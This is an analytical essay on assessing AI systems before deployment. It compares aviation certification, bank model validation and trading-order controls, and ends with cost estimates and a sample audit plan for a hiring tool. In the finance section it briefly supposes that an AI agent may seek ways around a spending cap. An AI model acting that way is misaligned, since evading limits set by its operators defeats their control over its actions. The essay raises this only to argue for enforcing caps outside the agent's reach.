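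A failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as about once in a billion flight hours. They based this figure on a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner could suffer about 100 different catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them.

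For mechanical parts, engineers can often calculate whether a design meets the target. If each of two separate pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software is different because it fails when an unusual situation exposes a design error, rather than from wear. Every copy of the program contains the same error.

### Why no test can demonstrate the target

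NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli examined this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). By the 3/n rule, showing that a program fails no more than once in a billion hours takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342 years on a thousand computers running day and night.

Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. One is to record how failures become rarer as programmers correct errors, and to project the trend forward. But the projection would have to extend far beyond the data, and collecting enough data would again take too long. The other is to have several teams write the same program separately and have the aircraft use the output that most of the programs agree on.

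Suppose three teams each write a program that fails once in 100,000 hours, and the system uses the majority output. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail in the same hour about three times in ten billion hours, well within the target of one failure in a billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand affects two programs at once, the majority will be wrong about once in 100 million hours, which is ten times too often. Ruling this out by testing would require measuring how often the programs fail together, which also takes billions of hours. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 programs that students had written for the same task on a million test cases, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

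Regulators therefore examine how the maker developed the software. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, the most critical programs must meet 71 objectives and the least critical ones that still need checking must meet 26. The maker must trace each requirement for the aircraft to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. The evidence for this approach is the safety record of airliners, which have relied on such software for decades with very few fatal accidents due to coding errors. Nobody has proved that meeting the 71 objectives limits failures to one in a billion hours.

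### Machine learning in the cockpit

This method depends on someone having written the requirements that the code carries out. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in 2024, the FAA explains why this fails for a neural network. The designer can state what the network should do, such as find a runway in a camera image, but training sets its thousands of internal weights, and no engineer can trace a particular weight back to a requirement. The ways the network could fail are also hard to list.

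The FAA separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. It expects existing rules to be adequate for learned systems once engineers have developed new ways to check them. The maker of a learned system may collect data in flight and use it to train an updated version, but each version must go through safety assurance before use. The FAA treats systems that learn in flight as a research topic. They might need new rules, such as continuous monitoring or repeated certification.

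The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed stricter specifications in November 2025. They would bar systems in certified use from learning during operation and require makers to retrain them offline and document every change, EASA told the trade publisher Halldale for *Navigating the Runway*.

EASA proposes "learning assurance" to make up for the missing link between code and requirements. The maker declares the conditions in which the system will work, shows that the training data represent them, and tests the model on data it has not seen. For a camera that guides landings, the conditions might be daylight, dry weather and paved runways. The maker would then need images from the whole range of these conditions, and some way to detect that the aircraft has left them.

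Butler and Finelli's arithmetic still applies, so even a million test images processed without error would fall far short of demonstrating the target. EASA's 2024 guidance therefore excludes the most common kind of machine learning, which uses labelled training data, from components at the two highest of five levels of criticality, at least at first. Where the training data have no labels, the guidance allows machine learning only in components at the second-lowest level.

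Pilots and EASA disagree about how well people need to understand an AI system. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. EASA accepts that engineers may be unable to explain a model fully, but the maker must then limit the remaining risk in other ways, such as having a simpler program take over when the model behaves oddly. EASA's position seems more practical for minor functions, but this safeguard works only if the simpler program detects the problem.

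EASA may also start to give credit for the accidents a system prevents. The essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) reports that, under a June 2026 draft, a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for checks one level less strict, unless a failure would be catastrophic. This partly answers Thierer's complaint that regulators ignore the harm done by keeping a product out of use.

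Aviation is still working out how to check AI. A joint American and European standard for machine learning in aircraft had a target date of June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but EUROCAE now gives the end of December. The FAA is learning from individual projects, and it also uses AI itself. Johnsson (2026) reports in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool* that Democrats on the House transportation committee want Congress's auditors to review how the agency assessed the tool's risks.

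### What the 737 MAX assessment missed

Boeing built the 737 MAX by fitting larger engines to an old design, which changed how the aircraft handled in steep climbs. To compensate, it added MCAS, a program with no machine learning that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty readings from a single sensor on each flight set off MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control. The two crashes killed 346 people.

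American law lets the FAA authorise an aircraft manufacturer's employees to check compliance on the agency's behalf. According to the US Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work included the safety assessment that covered MCAS.

Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful during flight testing, and some FAA officials responsible for the aircraft never learned of the change. Boeing also rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, which helped justify relying on one sensor. For that rating, Boeing assumed pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within about four seconds.

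Boeing had tested that assumption in a simulator by activating MCAS without simulating a broken sensor, which on the real flights set off several other alarms at once. A congressional investigation later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic.

By March 2019 the MAX fleet had made fewer than a million flights, so MCAS had caused catastrophes at something like a thousand times the permitted rate. Monitoring after the first crash did not prevent the second. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It had warned pilots about the fault, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

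The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once each time they show a steep angle, and can't overpower the pilots. A 2020 law requires makers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems. The FAA must also approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and may not delegate decisions on critical new features until it has reviewed the maker's assumptions about pilots. The FAA has since looked more closely at later versions of the MAX. *FAA Clears Boeing 737 MAX 10 Certification After FMS Review* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that certification of the MAX 10 resumed only after the FAA had reviewed an anomaly in its flight software and found no safety risk.

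Like the FAA, an AI regulator would be tempted to delegate checks to developers because their engineers know the products best. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring only the provider to check most stand-alone high-risk systems before launch.

### Independent validation inside banks

A large bank generally needs its supervisor's approval to use its own model to calculate how much capital it must hold. Supervisors don't approve credit scorecards one by one. Instead, in 2011 American regulators issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, in which they told banks to have every model validated by people who had not built it and had no stake in its approval. The validators were to examine the reasoning behind the model, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. The bank was to review each model at least once a year.

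Such a check failed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. Traders in the bank's London office had exceeded a risk limit, and within days its reviewers approved a new model that cut the measured risk from $132 million to $66 million. A later internal investigation found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made price movements look half as large. The reviewers had also been under pressure to finish quickly. The traders went on to lose at least $6.2 billion, although the model was only one of several causes.

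In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Banks should still generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent business need may start earlier if it adds safeguards, such as limits on the model's use. The new guidance drops the fixed yearly review. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

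It also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. *OCC, Fed, and FDIC Just Replaced SR 11-7* (Leung, 2026) reports that regulators plan to ask for comments on AI models separately. For now, American banks have detailed advice on validating an ordinary credit model but not on validating a chatbot that advises customers.

Even for a credit model, validation mainly protects the bank. The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and its examples are losses, reporting errors and bad management decisions. A model that predicts defaults accurately could pass validation while penalising Black applicants, unless the bank also tests it under fair-lending law. Massachusetts alleges that Earnest's model penalised Black applicants. Regulators have also withdrawn their 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, according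 to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

In March 2026, Nigeria's central bank ordered financial institutions to install automated systems against money laundering and fraud. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) point out in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* that the bank requires yearly audits afterwards but sets no standard for evaluating a system before purchase. They tested six commercial language models on 150 messages in Nigerian formats, and several flagged most of the genuine bank messages as suspicious or fraudulent. Common safety benchmarks contain no such messages, so a buyer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the fault.

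### Controls on orders instead of algorithms

Trading software changes too often for a regulator to approve each version. Since 2011, the US Market Access Rule has instead required brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The broker's system must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. These controls can work even if nobody understands the program that produced the order. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

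Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock traders, had no effective limits in place when its trading software malfunctioned in August 2012. In July, a technician installing new software on eight servers missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The new software reused a signal that had once activated an old trading function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old function, which kept sending orders because it no longer detected when a customer's order had been filled.

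The server generated more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. Its staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails mentioning the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them.

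Testing the new program could not have revealed this fault, because it was in the installation. A limit on orders could have contained it. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. Knight built up positions of about $6.65 billion, or nearly $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. The Market Access Rule had applied for a year by then. In 2013, after the loss, the Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million for breaking it.

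Since 2018, the EU has required trading firms to test an algorithm away from the live market, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise its use. The law also requires a staged release, in which the firm first runs the algorithm with limits on the number of products, orders and exchanges. The firm must be able to cancel all its orders at once. Regulators can ask how an algorithm works, but they don't approve it before use.

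Limits help only if they are tight. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion and let the rest through to a program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The trader had dismissed a pop-up that listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling.

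### What the two fields have in common with AI

| | Aviation | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Product stability | A design lasts for decades, and significant changes need approval | Firms may change models and trading programs every week |
| Incident investigation | An independent agency investigates and publishes its findings | The firm or its regulator investigates and often publishes nothing |
| Who pays | Passengers with their lives; then makers, airlines and insurers | Often the firm itself, but also customers and sometimes taxpayers |
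| Examiner's access | Full design data, though the maker's staff do much of the checking | Wide access inside banks, but little to models bought from outside vendors |

AI products change more like trading software than like aircraft. A lender that kept its model fixed between reviews could submit to something like type certification. A developer that updates a general model every month would have to release updates less often or accept checks on only part of each one.

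Aviation's method of investigating accidents would be easier to adopt than its method of approving designs. Crash investigators are independent of the regulator, so they can criticise it, and flight recorders give them evidence without the maker's cooperation. EASA wants AI systems in aircraft to record data for the same purpose. After the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, outside investigators worked at OpenAI's offices and needed the company's help.

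Knight's case also weakens the argument that companies take enough care when they bear the cost of their mistakes. Knight bore almost all of this loss and nearly went bankrupt, yet it had not required a second person to check the installation. Shavell's model assumes that firms know their own risks, but Knight did not know its own.

Aviation's safety record doesn't show that the same methods would make AI safe, because regulators achieved it with software whose behaviour engineers had specified. EASA's limits on machine learning reflect this. Finance offers better evidence for restricting what a system can do. A bank that lets an AI agent make payments could cap the amount per hour without understanding how the agent works. But a cap only works on something a computer can measure at the moment of action, such as money or the number of messages sent, so it couldn't prevent unfair loan refusals.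 An AI agent may also look for ways around a cap, which a trading program normally doesn't do, so the bank would have to enforce the cap on a system that the agent can't alter.

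## What assessment before deployment needs and what it costs

The checks in medicine, aviation and banking need a fixed point at which they apply, something to compare the product with, evidence, a competent assessor and someone able to act on the result. Each exists somewhere for AI, but no law in force combines all five, except for a few regulated products such as medical devices.

### When the check applies, and to what use

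Assessing a system before deployment requires knowing in advance when it will be deployed. Nobody can predict when an accident like the Hugging Face break-in will happen, so a workable rule would require assessment before events that the company controls, such as letting other employees use a model or connecting an agent to the internet.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to examine how a company uses its models internally and protects them from theft. California's frontier law partly covers internal use by requiring large developers to report to the state on the catastrophic risks they have assessed from it. These reports are exempt from public records requests, according to a summary by the California Legislature. The law doesn't cover lesser harms from internal use, such as a company ranking its own staff with a faulty model.

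The assessor also needs to know what the system is for and whom it will affect. Canada's questionnaire and Article 27 of the EU's AI Act require some deployers to provide this information, and makers of medical devices must state an intended use. With a general-purpose model, only the deployer can specify the use, and the deployer needs a contract that obliges the developer to supply test results and announce changes. Few small businesses could get such terms from a frontier developer.

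### A baseline for comparison

A system's error rate means little unless people know how often the current procedure goes wrong. A hiring program that rejects 15% of qualified applicants improves on recruiters who reject 25%, but not on recruiters who reject 10%. The Colorado child protection trial allowed this kind of comparison because the county handled some cases without the algorithm's score.

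Most organisations have records of their past decisions but don't know which ones were wrong, because they rarely learn what happened to the people they turned away. They can partly fill this gap by asking experienced staff to decide a sample of old cases again. Neither Article 27 nor New York City's hiring law requires this. This review is best done before launch, because staff who have worked with a program for a year may no longer judge cases as they did without it.

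### Access to the model, data and records

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit of a frontier developer could provide. At the first, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company. At the fourth, they can rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two infeasible for now, so a developer determined to mislead its auditors could probably still do so.

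Developers usually give auditors access through individual contracts that the public seldom sees, and they can influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether it is published. Auditors would need to examine the model's internals, read records of its training and of safety decisions, and interview staff. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few auditors would read it under a confidentiality agreement.

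New York is building its own ability to test models. On 10 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University that will bring together more than 80 researchers to test frontier systems independently, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026). They will use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing programme. This addresses the shortage of experts and computers, but not of access. The researchers can examine any model that is free to download, but they need the developer's cooperation to look inside a closed one. New York's frontier law requires developers to publish safety information, but not to open their models and records to the centre.

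### Assessors who don't depend on the maker

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The other law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of auditors by 2029 and then bans unregistered auditors from selling audits of compliance with state law. In State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom later required the agency to publish the criteria for verifiers by May 2027, eight months before the legal deadline.

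Neither law requires anyone to hire an auditor before launching a system. The text of SB 813 rules out reading it as such a requirement, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. Illinois goes further by requiring yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), but a model could be on sale for months before its first audit.

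BSA, a software industry group, objected that California should first have decided where independent verification is needed, and warned against favouring particular testing methods too early. This is a fair criticism of a law that certifies auditors without specifying what they must audit. But a later law requiring audits would achieve little without qualified auditors.

The auditors' income is a harder problem, because an auditor has a reason to please a client who might hire it again. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that a verifier may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but this doesn't remove that incentive. AB 1405 bans auditors from seeking a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version would also have barred them from working there for 12 months afterwards, close to the cooling-off period that Brundage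 and colleagues recommend.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are paid strongly affects what they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For about half the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, and their factories polluted less. The experiment made several changes at once, and pollution is easier to measure than unfairness, but an AI regulator could copy all the changes.

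An auditor owned separately from the company it audits isn't necessarily independent. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that New York City's definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditor's relationship with the company, not what evidence the auditor sees or whether its tools rely on the same underlying technology as the system being audited. An auditor who used one language model to grade another from the same family might miss errors that both models make.

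Government assessors need some independence too. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as outside assessors in the National Security Agency's review of frontier models. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. But the Defense Department, which includes the agency, sponsors several of them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

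### Criteria, refusal and reassessment

The criteria for passing have to exist before the test, or the company can call any result good enough. The FDA had such criteria for Bayesian's sepsis tool, but Anthropic set no measurable condition for releasing its Mythos-class models. In November 2026 California's government proposed that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). It also proposed independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A regulator can publish the passing score but keep the test questions secret, so that developers know the target but can't train a model on the answers.

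Someone also needs the power to delay a launch until the system passes its assessment. The FDA has this power for medical devices, as do notified bodies for some products in Europe. California proposes a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. That would be valuable against a dangerous agent, but it applies only once a system is running, and a state can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

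These proposals are not yet law. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*, reports that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on them and that Newsom planned an order for the second week of December to help agencies prepare. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue independent verification and "real shutdown authority".

Finally, a passing result has to expire when the system or its use changes. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically if an assumption stops being true. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a review, software would monitor smaller changes, and auditors would return periodically to examine slower-moving matters such as management. The FDA's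 change control plans and Earnest's settlement already work partly like this. Elsewhere, a deployer may not know that its provider has updated the model.

### What delay has cost in medicine

The best-known evidence that advance checks do harm is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), which studied the 1962 American law requiring drug companies to prove their products worked. After the law passed, the number of new drugs fell from around 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman used earlier sales and drug launches to estimate how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed most of the drop to it. He calculated that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines.

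Later research supports part of this. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) compared the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The American law probably made the US decline worse, but something else was also making drugs harder to find.

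Peltzman's estimate of the benefits is weaker. He assumed that if a drug didn't work, doctors would notice and its sales would fall. But doctors had kept prescribing many of the drugs that the FDA's review of older products found ineffective, so sales figures probably understate the value of removing useless drugs.

A regulator can also reduce the delay without dropping the check. From 1992, American drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines for its reviews. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that faster access to drugs saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But deadlines can lead to hasty decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved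 shortly before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons.

The harm from delaying an AI system depends on what people do in the meantime. If a tool would prevent ten deaths a month and nothing else can do its job, a three-month delay leads to 30 deaths. The same delay to a program that ranks job applicants mostly means that recruiters keep reading applications themselves. Castro predicts that approval would delay AI models and add compliance costs, but doesn't estimate either.

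### Estimates for the EU's AI Act

Estimates of the cost of checking high-risk AI systems in Europe date from 2021, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Commission expected a provider to spend €6,000–7,000 on meeting the requirements for an average system costing €170,000 to build, plus €3,000–7,500 on verification. A study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues put the maximum at €29,277 per system, or about 17% of the building cost, for a company that had done none of the required work. A company without a quality management system (written procedures for building and checking its products) would also have to spend €193,000–330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

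*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), written by Benjamin Mueller for Castro's organisation, the Center for Data Innovation, gave a much larger figure. It estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Laurer, Renda and Yeung replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that Mueller had misused their numbers. The 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be a small minority, and only to companies that didn't already meet any of the Act's requirements.

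Their objection is sound, so the €31 billion estimate is probably far too high. But the lower estimates also need updating, because they predate the fundamental rights impact assessment and the rules for general-purpose models. Nobody can measure real spending on the high-risk duties until companies have to comply in December 2027.

### Whether the costs favour large firms

Fixed costs weigh most on small companies. If a quality system costs €193,000, a company with 20 high-risk products pays €9,650 for each, while a start-up with one product pays the whole amount. The Act lets the smallest firms use simplified procedures, which narrows the gap.

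In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), Ariel Stern found that the first company to seek FDA approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited about seven months longer for approval than the companies that followed. Small firms were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approval became faster once the FDA published guidelines on what it wanted to see, which is another reason to set criteria beforehand.

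Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2023) examines what happened when the FDA relaxed its rules for some types of device but not others. It reports that more companies entered the market and that invention increased, especially among small and inexperienced firms. Serious injuries and deaths did not measurably increase, and for some devices they fell, perhaps because makers that lost the protection of FDA approval had more to fear from lawsuits. This is the strongest evidence here against requiring approval for moderate risks. But the FDA had chosen devices that it already knew well, so the result may not apply to new AI systems.

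Ordinary compliance rules can also deter small firms. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after Europe's data protection law took effect, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have survived only by misusing personal data, so their disappearance may not have been a loss to the public.

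### What a check would have to prevent

These costs have to be weighed against the harm a check would prevent. Suppose a check costs €37,000, roughly the maximum for requirements and verification together, excluding a new quality system. If one system in 100 would do serious harm and checks stop half of those, preventing one harm takes 200 checks and costs €7.4 million. If one system in ten would do serious harm, the cost falls to €740,000.

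Stopping one scheme as costly as Robodebt or the Dutch childcare benefits affair would save enough to pay for thousands of checks, provided the assessor had the power to stop it. Earnest's settlement was far smaller, although it doesn't measure what borrowers lost. Nobody knows what share of AI systems would do serious harm, so nobody can say whether checking all of them would be worth the money. Checking is much more likely to be worthwhile for systems that make important decisions about many thousands of people.

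### A specification for a hiring tool

Suppose an American employer gets 20,000 applications a year for customer-service jobs and wants a program to choose the quarter of applicants it will interview. A state agency picks an auditor from its register and pays it from a fund to which employers contribute. The program's provider hands over the exact version it will supply and confirms that it did not train the program on the test applications. The employer hands over last year's applications and its recruiters' decisions. The limits below are illustrative. In practice, the agency would set them before anyone saw a result.

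| What the auditor examines | Time | Result that stops the launch |
|---|---|---|
| The program's choices on all of last year's applications | Weeks 3–6 | A racial group or sex has a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's |
| 1,000 applications, each run again with only the name changed | Weeks 3–6 | The decision changes in more than 1% of pairs |
| 1,200 old applications that two recruiters judge again without seeing the earlier decision | Weeks 3–6 | The program could plausibly reject at least five percentage points more of the qualified applicants than recruiters did |
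| The application form, tried by 20 people with various disabilities | Weeks 3–6 | Anyone can't complete it and has no equivalent alternative |
| A silent run, in which the program scores new applicants but recruiters decide without seeing the scores | Weeks 7–14 | The selection rates break the 80% limit |

The first two weeks are for preparing the data. Using all 20,000 applications costs little and makes the first test much more precise. Suppose half the applicants are white and a tenth are Black, and the program selects 25% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.8. In a sample of 4,000 applications, the 95% confidence interval for that ratio would run from about 0.65 to 0.99, so the gap could be severe or almost absent. With all 20,000, the interval narrows to about 0.73 to 0.88. If many applicants don't state their race, the auditor has to report the result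 as inconclusive, and the employer has to collect better data during the silent run.

For the third test, "plausibly" means that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval reaches five points. If 600 of the 1,200 applicants are qualified, and the program and the original recruiters disagree about a fifth of those 600, the margin of error is about 3.6 points. A program exactly as good as the recruiters would pass roughly four times in five, and one five points worse would pass about one time in 40. With a larger sample, fewer good programs would fail, but the recruiters would have to spend more time.

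The agency has ten working days to decide and publishes its reasons. If the program fails, the provider can repair it and try again on a new set of job applications. If it passes, a recruiter reviews every rejection among the first 2,000 applicants. The pass expires after a year, or sooner if the provider changes the model, the employer uses it for another kind of job, or the program breaches the 80% limit in a quarterly check.

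Two auditors working full time for six weeks at $200 an hour would cost $96,000. The recruiters would spend about 400 hours on the old applications, at ten minutes each, which adds $20,000 at $50 an hour. The total, $116,000, is $5.80 for each of 20,000 applicants, not including the cost of supervising the silent run. An employer with 500 applicants a year would pay $232 for each, which is far too much. The provider could instead pay for one set of tests on applications pooled from many small employers. Each employer would then only have to check that its own jobs and applicants resemble those in the pool.
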